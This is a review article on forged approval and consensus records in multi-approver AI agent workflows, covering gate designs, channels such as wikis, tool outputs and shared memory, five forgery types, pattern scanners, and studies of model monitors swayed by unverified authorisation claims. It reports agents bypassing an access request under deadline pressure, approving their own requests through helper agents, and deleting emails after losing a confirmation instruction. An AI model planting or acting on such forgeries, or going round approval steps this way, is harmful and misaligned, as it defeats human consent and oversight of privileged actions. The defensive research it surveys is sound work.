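# Forged quorum approvals and consensus records in multi-approver AI agent workflows

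## How multi-approver agent workflows decide that an action may run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as those that query a database, edit a file, send a message or change a server's settings. The model only produces text, and surrounding software turns that text into a request to another system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats that request as the point where a security decision belongs, because that is when the plan takes effect. Many requests can run unattended, but some organisations make the agent wait until several people, or several other agents, have approved the risky ones.

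A component of the workflow must then determine whether the approvers agreed. If it does this by reading text, false text works as well as true text, and the action can run without anyone's consent.

Suppose a company's deployment agent, which puts new versions of software into service, works out that a new release of the billing service needs port 8443 open to traffic from one partner company. A firewall filters network traffic, and a port is a numbered entrance through it. Opening a port to the wrong people could give them a way in, so company policy requires two of three named approvers to consent: the security team, the network team and the owner of the service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) control catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists firewall filtering rules as security-relevant information, alongside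 the management of cryptographic keys.

### The path of one action

The agent proposes an action by naming a tool and its arguments, such as a firewall, a port and a source of traffic. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for enterprise agent systems in which the system then saves a snapshot of the proposed call, sends a request to the approvers designated by the tool's policy, and suspends that line of work. The agent may work on other tasks in the meantime. If the call is approved, the system reloads the snapshot and resumes from the same point. After a rejection, it sends the agent a refusal with the approver's reasons.

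Here, an approver is a person or agent whose consent the workflow requires before an action runs. Workflows differ considerably in what they show approvers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that run computing clusters, in which a gateway holds the agent's call and shows a human the requester, the rationale, the exact arguments and a preview of the change.

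Each consent leaves an approval record, which is any data indicating that an approver consented to an action, such as a database row, a button press in a ticket, or a chat message. The two-of-three rule is a k-of-n quorum, which requires at least k of n named approvers to consent. A person or system often combines the separate records into a consensus record, a single entry indicating that the whole quorum agreed, such as a vote tally.

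The last two components are the gate, which decides whether the proposed action may run, and the executor, which holds the privileges to carry it out, in this case the firewall credentials. In a small system, one program or the agent itself may fill both roles.

Not every action should reach the approvers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three stages: rules that block dangerous actions, rules that allow low-risk ones, and human review for the rest. The gate is meant to prevent approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" reflexively after too many prompts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a similar scheme in which reads run automatically, changes to a live system need approval, and the gateway refuses deletions on a live system.

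Quorum approval is still less common for agents than approval by a single user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared how agent systems ask for permission while running. Most of the 15 systems it covered ask the user to approve individual commands or calls, with allow or deny as the minimal choice. The practice of asking several parties comes from older systems.

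### Why organisations ask for more than one approval

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still use, calls this idea separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one because different people can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The tutorial's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy still applies the military version in its *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, which aims to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

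Offices use a broader rule called separation of duties, under which no one should hold enough privileges to misuse a system alone. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce the rule statically, by defining roles that the same user may never combine, or dynamically, at the moment of access. The two-person rule is dynamic, since any authorised user may act first and any other authorised user may act second. Finance departments are now applying separation of duties to agents. The payments trade outlet PYMNTS reports an emerging rule that nobody should be able to do all three of requesting, approving and executing a payment.

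A quorum can reduce the chance that a bad request is approved. Suppose each approver wrongly approves a bad request one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. A single approver lets 10% of bad requests through. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance that at least two approvers err is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or just under 3%. Most of the benefit depends on the mistakes being unrelated. Approvers who collude are no better than one approver, which is why the NIST catalogue suggests rotating approvers. It also says organisations should weigh the delay from requiring several approvals where public safety needs an immediate response.

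The rule also applies to AI approvers, but who counts as a different party is more complicated. On GitHub, a code-hosting platform, users propose software changes as "pull requests", and a project can require a number of approvals before a change goes in. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the company's AI reviewer, Copilot, can now submit an approval that counts towards that number. The setting is off by default, and new changes to the code cancel Copilot's approval just as they would a human's. When Copilot is the author, the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* prevent the person it asks to review its finished work from supplying one of the required approvals, so another reviewer must do so. Presumably this is because the person who set the agent to work is closer to an author than to an independent reviewer.

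The same concern applies to two reviewing agents. If they run on the same model and read the same ticket, they will probably make some of the same mistakes, and the 3% rises back towards 10%.

### Two ways to build the gate

Back at the firewall, the company has to decide how its gate will learn that two approvers consented.

In one version, a language model acts as the gate. Its context (the text it receives before it answers) contains the policy, the proposed change and any text that has accumulated around the task, such as messages from other agents, a ticket or a page from the internal wiki. Some of that text reports that security and network agreed, so the model treats the two-of-three requirement as met and calls the firewall tool. This design is attractive because approvals arrive by chat, ticket and email in no fixed format, and a language model can handle them all without anyone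 writing an integration.

A forged approval is an approval or consensus record for consent that was never given, or was not given to this action. If two teams must approve opening a port, an attacker who can forge approvals doesn't have to deceive either team. The attacker only needs to get one false line to whatever reads the approvals, and if that line is a tally, it replaces both teams' consent. Raising the quorum from two to three adds very little protection when the gate relies on a written tally, because a forger can change the number just as easily.

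In the other version, the gate is ordinary code. Approvers record their decisions through their own logged-in sessions, in a store that the agent cannot write to. When the agent proposes the change, the code looks up the records for that proposal, counts how many of the three listed approvers have approved it, and blocks the change if fewer than two have. Messages in the agent's context about who agreed do not affect the count.

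Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by a product manager who builds such systems, describes a design of this kind for access to a usage dashboard in an analytics application. A separate service holds the permission to change access, and the agent never sees that service's credential. Once the designated approver has agreed, the service looks up the details of the grant (whose account, which dashboard, what level of access) in the workflow's own records rather than using the agent's description of the request. The article opens with a testing incident that involved no attacker. A tester mentioned to the assistant that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, and within seconds the agent skipped the access request it was supposed to file and tried the permission system directly. Code has to control the agent's access to the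 privilege, because an over-helpful agent can otherwise bypass the approval step. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object for authority.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests a system that intercepts each tool call and checks it against a fixed policy before it runs. In a live contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers who tried to talk the model into an unauthorised action succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, which by design leaves much of the decision to the model. A comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive policy. The result supports putting the decision in code, though Uchibeke was testing his own design. The attackers also used general persuasion rather than forged approvals, so the result does not show how often a forged quorum would work.

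Checking approvals in code does not by itself prevent forgery. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that an agent cannot escape an approval requirement by delegating. If any agent along a chain of calls needs approval for an action, the requirement holds for the whole chain until "approval evidence is present". The proof is short and looks sound, since the chain's requirement is a logical "or" over its members' requirements. But the protection depends on what the system accepts as evidence. If the program accepts a field that an agent filled in, the agent can still forge an approval by entering a false value, just as it could by writing a false statement in prose.

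### The confused deputy

That false line usually arrives through indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions or false claims in material that an agent reads while working, such as a document or the output of a tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to pass the candidate. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. A forged approval can be subtler because it need not contain an instruction. It can simply state that two teams agreed, if the model's own instructions already tell it to act on their agreement.

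The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote it, using its own permission to write to a file that the user had no right to change.

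A confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged one leads to misuse its authority. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and its own licence, with no way to express which it was using at a given moment. His remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. To make the compiler use the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, which the user did not have.

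The firewall executor is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It is allowed to open ports, and a false tally on a wiki page can make it open one for the page's author, who is not. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a test system around this pattern. In it, a low-privilege agent retrieves a document containing an invented approval, and a reviewing agent has to judge the document before an executor acts. Hardy thought that a better design could fix the compiler. David C accepts that for classical software but calls language models "inherently confusable", because they only predict the next token and have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He advises designers to use safeguards that are not themselves language models to constrain what the system can do. That seems right for a gate, where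 the model may propose opening the port but should not decide whether the quorum exists.

### Sender, consent and permission

"Was this approved?" sounds like one question. It runs together three, and a gate can get any of them wrong separately.

A message headed "Network team" may come from the network team, from another agent summarising a thread, or from an outsider who edited a page. Establishing who sent it is authentication, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. One way to do this is to use signed approvals, which are records with a cryptographic signature or authentication code that the gate can check.

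Deciding whether an action may run includes checking that the approvers consented to that specific action, since an authentic approval may be for a different one. The network team may have approved port 8443 for the test environment, for a different partner, or last month for a change that has already gone through. To stop someone from reusing last month's approval, a system can put a nonce in the record, which is a value that the gate accepts only once.

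An independent policy check determines from rules and trusted data whether an action is permitted, without relying on an agent's account. This check is needed because two approvers can agree, with full knowledge of the details, to something company rules forbid, such as exposing the billing service to any outside address. The rules may also have changed since they agreed, or one of them may have left the job. In Biometric Update's example, the service checks again just before it acts that the requester is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

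One kind of check is easily mistaken for another. Safin and colleagues wrote that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Passing a policy check can likewise be mistaken for approval. If the rules allow partner traffic on port 8443 in principle, an independent policy check passes even if neither security nor network ever saw the request. The quorum exists for actions that are allowed only in some circumstances, where someone must judge whether the current circumstances qualify.

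A workflow should pass along each claim of approval with a separate record of whether it has been checked. "Security and network approved" and "the gate found two matching records from security and network" can look nearly identical in a model's context. Only the second describes a check, and an outsider can type that sentence too, so the workflow has to keep the verification status where outsiders cannot write.

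## How a forged approval reaches the agent and what it replaces

Before opening port 8443, a deployment agent may read the change ticket, a wiki page about firewall rules, the output of a monitoring tool, a message from a reviewing agent and its own notes from last week. Any of these sources can contain a forged statement that the security and network teams agreed to the change. Different people can write to each source, and if the agent believes the statement, the check it skips depends on which source the statement came from.

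Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, sorted attacks on a six-agent test system by entry point. They counted 14 routes: three through the user's input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator, which assigns work to the other agents. Injections through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time. That figure is only a loose guide to how often a false approval would succeed, because it covers injections of every kind and comes from workshop slides with little detail on method.

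### Where the false text enters

Retrieved documents probably have the widest set of authors. Every employee may be able to edit the company wiki, and a shared folder may also hold files from suppliers and customers. A false page can look official because it uses the company's template and appears in the same internal search as the real firewall policy. The search tool often returns a passage without its edit history, so the agent cannot see who wrote it. The false approval may also be invisible to human readers. Sunglasses' *State Sync Poisoning in AI Agents*, a chapter from the attack catalogue of an open-source text scanner, includes false authorisations in the alt text of images on web pages. An agent that believes the page has not checked whether its author could speak for the security team.

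Safin and colleagues used this channel in their test system to deliver an invented approval with a confidence score and a claimed source. Their reviewing agent did not know the document's source, yet it approved none of the unsafe tasks, even with every authorisation check switched off. But the forgery still disrupted the workflow, because the agent found it suspicious and blocked 59% of the legitimate tasks. The researchers think the agent reacted this way because the forgery was so conspicuous, and that a more plausible one might get through. They tested only one model.

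Tool outputs mix text from several authors. When the agent looks up the change ticket, the ticketing system may return both a status computed by its own code and a comment that any requester could type. A log search may return text that strangers sent to the server. All of this looks official because the agent called the tool itself and the fields are neatly labelled. The agent still has to check who wrote each field, because logging in to the ticketing system authenticates only the system.

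The agent's own software can make a forged approval look more trustworthy. Sunglasses' *Policy Scope Redefinition* lists a published security advisory for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw placed the contents of wake-up messages from other programs in the channel it reserves for trusted system instructions. A false approval that arrived this way would have looked as if the agent's operator had written it.

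Messages from other agents look official in large part because they come from inside the workflow. A message from the "compliance agent" arrives over an internal connection, in the expected format, from a component whose job is to approve things. But anyone who writes text that the agent reads can influence what it sends. In Paul and Nandy's example, a compliance agent reads a poisoned tool response and passes an approval to the orchestrator, which assumes the review has been done and forwards the approval without checking it. Authenticating the sender would not have helped, since the message really did come from the compliance agent.

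An agent can also pass on a false approval without approving anything. A research agent that summarises the wiki page may turn "this page claims that security approved" into "security approved". *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes how a summary or memory step can drop an "unverified" label in the same way.

Shared state includes task boards, workflow checkpoints and the memory that agents keep between sessions. Often every agent in the workflow can write to it, including the least privileged. Sunglasses' chapter on the subject argues that a poisoned status board can look more trustworthy than the original evidence because it appears structured, current and central to operations. That seems right. A false entry in memory can also last, so one written in March can still count in June, when nobody remembers where it came from. An agent that relies on it skips checking the original approval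 and whether it still holds. Rereading the memory does not help, because it returns the same record.

Safin and colleagues also attacked through shared state. They replaced the reviewing agent with a compromised routine that wrote an approval without calling a model, and the executor accepted whatever it found. When there were no authorisation checks, the unsafe action ran in 100% of trials. Because nothing checked the record in those trials, the result doesn't show that models trust memory more than documents.

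### Five ways to forge the same approval

The channel determines who can plant a forgery, while the check that would catch it depends on what the forgery gets wrong. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a gate on 313 cases, 31 of which concern the approval itself. These include invented approval identifiers, reused approvals, identifiers from a different operation, and actions that change after approval. The firewall example needs a slightly longer list.

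The simplest forgery is an entirely invented record. It might name the head of security and the head of network as approvers and give a time and a ticket number, although neither person has seen the request. These details make the record more convincing but also easier to disprove, since anyone can look up the ticket or call either person.

A tally with no votes behind it, such as "two of three approvers agreed", is hard to check because it gives no name to call and no ticket to look up. A false tally can also arise without an attacker. If the security approver says yes and the network approver replies with a question, a careless summary can record the question as a second yes.

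A real approval can also end up attached to the wrong action. Someone might present the network team's approval for the test environment as approval for the live system, or change the action after it was approved, so that a rule for one partner's address becomes a rule for any address. In both cases the names and times on the approval are correct. Calling the approver may even make things worse, because a network engineer asked "did you approve port 8443?" will truthfully answer yes. The question has to include the environment, the source of the traffic and the date.

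Consent can also be credited to the wrong approver. A junior engineer's approval may be recorded as the network team lead's, or one person may approve under two names and count twice towards the quorum. With agents, this can happen without anyone lying about a name. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If the deployment agent asks a helper agent to agree, and the workflow records the helper's answer as the service owner's, then the deployment agent has supplied one of the two approvals for its own request to open the port.

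Finally, someone can present an expired or revoked approval as valid. The network team agreed on Monday and withdrew its approval on Tuesday, after hearing that the partner had been hacked, but the agent's memory still contains Monday's record, which was true when it was made.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested how five agent-memory systems handle revoked policies. The researchers loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and let a model choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The revocations failed in three ways. Some systems never recorded the revocation when they took in plain text that contradicted the old policy. One recorded it but hid it from the application, and two could return the revoked policy even though its status was available. Those two ranked the revoked policy above its replacement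 in every scenario, and the agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). Filtering out records marked as revoked reduced that number to zero.

Two caveats apply. One of those two systems, mem0, filters out expired records by default, and the researchers switched that filter off for the test. They also studied revoked policies rather than revoked approvals of single actions, but a memory system that returns an old policy without its revocation mark would presumably do the same with an old approval. In one scenario, which is close to a quorum, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a deployment. An agent that follows an outdated rule like that requires fewer votes, so nobody has to forge one.

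Shen and colleagues also note that checking where a record came from would not catch this, because the organisation wrote the revoked policy itself. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the unsafe rate only from 43% to 37%. The model had no way to tell which of the two policies was the old one.

### When the approver is compromised

In all five forgeries, the record is wrong about what the approvers consented to or whether their consent still stands. A compromised approver is a different problem. If an attacker takes over the network lead's account or a reviewing agent, the approval comes through the proper channel and refers to the right action. The record of what the account or agent did is accurate, so even a careful check by the gate will find nothing wrong with it.

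A quorum still offers some protection here because an attacker has to compromise approvers one at a time, and each remaining honest one reduces the risk. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) tested groups of five validators in which the compromised ones approved everything. When the rule required all five to agree, bad work passed less than 1% of the time with fewer than three compromised validators, 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four, and always with five. These figures fit a model in which each honest validator wrongly approves about 15% of bad work, independently of the others (0.148² ≈ 0.022).

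Under the strict rule, a single validator that always refuses can block all work, so an attacker who cannot get a bad change approved may still be able to stop good ones.

Forged approvals and compromised approvers sometimes overlap. Safin and colleagues call their memory attack a forgery, but the routine that wrote the approval had taken the place of the real reviewer. If that routine also held the reviewer's signing key, the gate could not distinguish the routine's approval from a real one. A useful test for defenders is whether the real approver's own session or key produced the record, because better record-keeping won't help much if it did.

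### Scanning text for forged approvals

One possible defence is to scan text for forgeries before the agent reads it. Sunglasses is a free Python library built for this. According to its *Full Machine-Readable Handbook* (2026), it had 856 detection patterns in May 2026. The scanner first undoes common disguises, such as encoded text and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. It then compares the result with its patterns and decides whether to block the text, hold it for review or let it through. For plain text this takes less than a millisecond on average.

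The catalogue has named patterns for every kind of forgery in the firewall example. "Fabricated Quorum Bypass" covers false claims that other agents have already approved an action, and "Quorum Vote Tally Forgery Policy Bypass" covers false counts. Other entries cover swapped approver identities, replayed approvals and revoked tokens. The chapter on policy scope also includes "Forged Approval Quorum Auto-Approve Override".

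An entry shows that someone thought of an attack and wrote a rule for it, not that the attack is common. One entry on forged attestations describes its material as "synthetic fixtures" (examples made up for testing). Two others have different names but identical descriptions. The number of entries about quorums therefore reflects how the project writes and files its patterns more than what attackers do.

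Most of the quorum entries look for a false approval combined with an instruction to skip or override a check. That should catch crude forgeries, but a careful forger can leave the instruction out. One entry, "Consent/approval laundering claim", looks for text claiming that approval already exists, without any request to bypass a check, but genuine approval records contain the same claim.

A scanner that sees only the text can't distinguish a forged approval from a real one with the same wording, however good its patterns. "Security and network approved the change" can be true one day and false the next, but the scanner must give the same answer both times, so it either lets the forgery through or blocks the real approval too. Telling them apart requires checking what the approvers did.

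The Sunglasses project lists plausible text with no tell-tale phrasing among the things its scanner does not catch, and adds that the scanner cannot determine whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to do so. The scanner detected all 64 attacks in an internal test and wrongly flagged one of 12 harmless texts, but the project describes its real-world detection rate as unknown. A later Sunglasses announcement reports 97.4% recall and 78.7% precision on the project's own labelled examples, so about one flag in five was a false alarm.

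Those false alarms matter more in an approval workflow, where nearly all claims of approval are true. If the rate of one in 12 held there, a company with 1,000 genuine approval messages a month would have to review about 83 of them by hand. Twelve texts are far too few to support that estimate, and the true rate could be higher because genuine approvals resemble forged ones much more than ordinary text does. ctxsentry, another pattern-based scanner, has similar limits. Its developers warn that it can miss new paraphrases and will flag harmless documentation about prompt injection.

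Scanning is still useful as a first filter because it can remove crude forgeries that might otherwise confuse a reviewer. Safin and colleagues' Observer, a filter that uses a language model, did roughly this in their tests. If the workflow uses signed approvals, Sunglasses advises verifying the signature before cleaning the text, because removing even a few words makes a valid signature fail.

### Has a forged quorum been used in a real attack?

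The work discussed here includes no documented case of a forged quorum approval in a real attack. Safin and colleagues, Jing, and Paul and Nandy all ran their attacks on test systems. The Sunglasses handbook reports three real attacks, none of which involved a quorum: a malware campaign, a supply-chain attack related to the coding agent Claude Code, and bots that probed websites for WordPress pages.

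The closest real-world evidence comes from published vulnerabilities in approval steps. One OpenClaw advisory in the Sunglasses catalogue describes how the fallback for a timed-out request could bypass a requirement for explicit approval. Another advisory concerns PraisonAI, an agent-building framework whose chat interface automatically approved shell commands regardless of the administrator's policy. These flaws show that approval steps fail in deployed software, but neither required a forged record, and an advisory does not establish that an attack took place.

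The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that forged quorums are rare. If a forgery had succeeded, the company's log would probably show an ordinary change with two approvals, and nobody would have much reason to investigate. A company could check its own records for forgeries by picking some past high-risk changes, showing the named approvers the exact details of each one, and asking whether they had approved it.

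## Why language models act on unverified claims of approval

A planted approval has an effect only if a model reads it and acts on it. Models don't always do so, and the reviewing model in Safin and colleagues' test refused a conspicuous forgery. But a model that acts as the gate for port 8443 usually has only the text it is given and can't check with the network team. Its decision then depends heavily on whether the text includes a warning that nobody has checked the claim, and agent workflows often drop such warnings in normal operation.

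Yibo Hu measured both effects in July 2026. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu calls the problem verification-status laundering, in which a claim of authorisation passes from one component to the next without the information that nobody verified it.

### The same claim with and without a warning

Hu wrote 40 risky actions and 16 safe ones by hand. The risky ones are acceptable only with proper authorisation. One opens port 8443 on a test system to a partner's office, and another merges a code change with one approval instead of the required two. Hu left out plainly harmful actions because a capable model would refuse them regardless of the accompanying note. The safe actions, such as restarting a test server that is returning errors, show whether a model has become reluctant to approve anything.

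A language model acting as the gate, which Hu calls a monitor, had to approve or refuse every action under four conditions. In the first, the request came with no claim of authorisation. The second added a note that read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". The third shortened the note to "this action is authorized", and the fourth put "VERIFIED" in front of that sentence.

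Nine of the eleven monitors were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were small by current standards, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For these, Hu recorded the probability each model assigned to "approve" and averaged it over the actions. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, run on their developers' servers and do not expose those probabilities, so Hu sampled five answers per action and counted the approvals.

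Hu defines two main effects as differences between approval rates:

- status-loss effect = approval with the mark removed − approval with the claim marked unverified
- authorisation-claim effect = approval with the mark removed − approval with no claim

Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the open models, approved 8.9% of the risky actions when the claim was marked unverified and 97.5% when the mark was missing, a difference of 88.6 percentage points (the status-loss effect). It approved 75.1% with no claim, so adding an unmarked claim raised approvals by 22.4 points (the authorisation-claim effect).

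The gap between those two results matters for forgery. The status-loss effect describes an honest workflow that had a warning and lost it. A forger never includes the warning, so the forger's gain is the difference between a bare claim and silence. For Qwen2.5-14B, about three quarters of the 88.6 points exist because the mark pushed approval far below the level the model reached with no claim. The other monitors show different mixtures, as the approval rates for risky actions (in %) and the two effects (in points) make clear:

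| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark removed | Marked verified | Status-loss effect | Claim effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67 | 78 | 85 | 81 | 7 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 8 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 50 | 88 | 94 | 38 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75 | 9 | 98 | 98 | 89 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 5 | 60 | 61 | 55 | 36 |
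| Mistral-7B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30 | 65 | 88 | 86 | 23 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 11 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 6 | 99 | 100 | 93 | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 48 | 100 | 100 | 52 | 23 |

Every monitor approved more actions when given a bare claim of approval, by 42 points on average. Five of them (the two largest Qwen models, Llama and the two hosted models) approved far fewer when the claim was marked as unverified. The other six still approved most of the risky actions. The oddest result was from Qwen2.5-3B, which approved 4% of the actions with no claim and 99% with a claim marked as unverified.

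Without the warning, the models treated claims that didn't say whether they had been checked much like claims marked "VERIFIED". Approval of the two kinds of claim differed by no more than six points on every monitor.

Removing the mark also removed the planner's name, so the missing name might have caused part of the effect. Hu tested this on three of the monitors by changing the wording. On a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-14B, the label "requester-reported" left approval at 87%, while "UNVERIFIED" lowered it to 16%. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three monitors. Telling a model that nobody checked a claim is evidently more effective than telling it who made the claim.

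Two things in the design make the results look somewhat cleaner than they are. The "risky" label is too broad in places, because the 40 actions include cancelling an optional design meeting, which most companies would let anyone do. A low approval rate also doesn't mean a monitor could tell good requests from bad, because the unverified mark cut Llama-3.1-8B's approval of the safe actions too, from 70% to 40%.

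Hu then repeated the test on requests that other researchers had written and labelled as harmful or unsafe, this time crediting the claim to "a supervisor". Averaged over nine open models, an unsupported claim raised approval from 15.6% to 29.8% on 754 harmful prompts from the WildGuard benchmark, and from 53.0% to 73.5% on 250 unsafe tool calls from the ATBench benchmark. Keeping the unverified mark on the claim resulted in average approval of 22.5% and 62.9%, still higher than with no claim.

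### How the warning disappears without an attacker

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a general pattern in which a weakly supported claim crosses a boundary, such as a tool call or another model, and comes out looking strongly supported without any new observation or valid inference. In the firewall example, a tool that summarises tickets might take a comment from the change ticket and put it in a field named "approvals".

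Hu gave claims marked as unverified to five models that write summaries and five that compress notes for an agent's memory, to measure how often ordinary components drop that marking. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether a reader of the output would still know that nobody had verified the claim. The summaries lost that fact outright in 10–13% of 60 cases, mostly because of the smallest summariser. The memory notes lost it in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model.

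Llama-3.1-8B didn't lose the status in any of its 12 summaries but lost it in 90% of its 50 memory notes, so testing a model on one task reveals little about how it will do on the other. The demand for brevity is presumably the cause, since a caveat looks like the easiest thing to cut. The judges were models rather than people, but they agreed with each other on 93% of the memory notes.

Hu also combined these steps into a full pipeline, in which one model summarised the marked claim, a second compressed the summary for memory, and a third, the monitor, decided whether to approve the action. Approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 81% with Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, from 4% to 67% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0% to 57% with Qwen2.5-14B. The monitors also rejected between 47% and 100% of safe requests when the mark was intact, but none after the pipeline. Qwen2.5-14B had rejected every request,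 safe or risky, when the mark was intact, so its initial 0% approval of risky actions is not evidence of good judgement.

A better summariser helps only a little. Hu tested one that kept the wording about verification 98% of the time, up from 59%. Approval of risky actions fell by about ten percentage points, to 48% and 43% on the two monitors in that test. With the original mark, those monitors had approved at most 4%.

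Sentence structure seems to explain this. The better summariser tended to write that the action "is authorized and within policy", then add in a separate sentence that verification was not available. A monitor that reads this gets authorization stated as fact, followed by a remark that could refer to something else, such as a system being offline. "The planner claims this, but nobody has verified it" gives the same information without that ambiguity. A word search for "verification" would pass both versions.

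Putting the warning back afterwards helped only partly. Each monitor had 15 risky cases in which the pipeline had erased the status. Adding a tag at the end of the note lowered approval of these by 15 to 27 percentage points, to between 41% and 69%. Placing the tag beside the claim worked better than placing it at the end, but Hu could compare the two positions on only four notes per monitor, because the other 11 had also lost the claim of authorisation and contained only the request. So part of the pipeline's effect probably doesn't depend on a surviving claim. Judging by the no-claim column above, some monitors seem to approve a plainly worded request if it carries no warning.

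When an agent updates its memory over weeks, the updates can also create permissions that nobody gave. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, built simulated company histories for procurement, cybersecurity and finance in which permissions changed over time. A writer model turned the history into memory, and an executor model that saw only that memory decided whether to carry out a request. In one example, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record with no authority over the permission lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds that description to the permission, and the executor orders reception refreshments.

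Executors carried out an average of 0.8% of unauthorised requests when writers read the whole history at once and stored it as structured records, and 27.7% when writers updated the records piece by piece, as a long-running agent would. Repetition was one cause. In procurement histories that differed only in how often someone restated a superseded permission, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four, so the rate did not keep rising with more repetition.

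The agent's own activity log also caused errors. When the researchers fed lines recording the executor's decisions back into memory, the writers created 171 permission records based only on those lines, compared with 4 in a control with neutral text. Some of those lines recorded that the agent had declined a request. In a firewall workflow, "escalated port 8443 to the network team" could similarly become a record of the network team's consent.

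Once a false permission was in memory, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the executors took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials. The 99.0% rate is weak evidence of gullibility, because the executors had no other source to consult and the researchers had chosen them for following correct memories exactly, but it does show that a careful executor is no protection when it can see only the memory. Cerruti and colleagues also cite a real case from February 2026, in which software condensed an email agent's context and dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

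### Authority and agreement

The closest evidence on why an unverified claim of approval influences a model comes from experiments that give a model a question, add a wrong answer with someone's endorsement, and count how often the model adopts it.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical problems, attributing endorsements of wrong answers to people at four levels of expertise. The more expert the endorser, the more often the models went wrong and the more confident they were in the wrong answer. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) examined three small open models answering medical questions and traced the effect to a late stage of processing, where the model's internal representation of the correct answer faded. It faded more as the claimed authority rose,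 and step-by-step reasoning restored it only partially. If approvals work the same way, a false record that names the head of security should influence a model more than one that names a junior engineer.

Developers already train models to agree less readily with users, but this training may not stop a model from deferring to a wiki page or a tool output, where a forged approval is likely to be. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that deference to sources is partly separate from agreement with users. A single note crediting a wrong answer to a verified source overturned 45–88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models. By altering a model's internal activity, they could suppress either behavior without equally affecting the other.

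A forger may not need to invent approvers to make a false tally persuasive. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six open models a question, inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and asked again. When the lines named nobody, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Crediting the lines to a panel of experts raised the rate to 79.4%, but crediting them to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%. Most of the effect came from the assertion itself, so "two of three approvers agreed" could work nearly as well as a record with two names and a timestamp.

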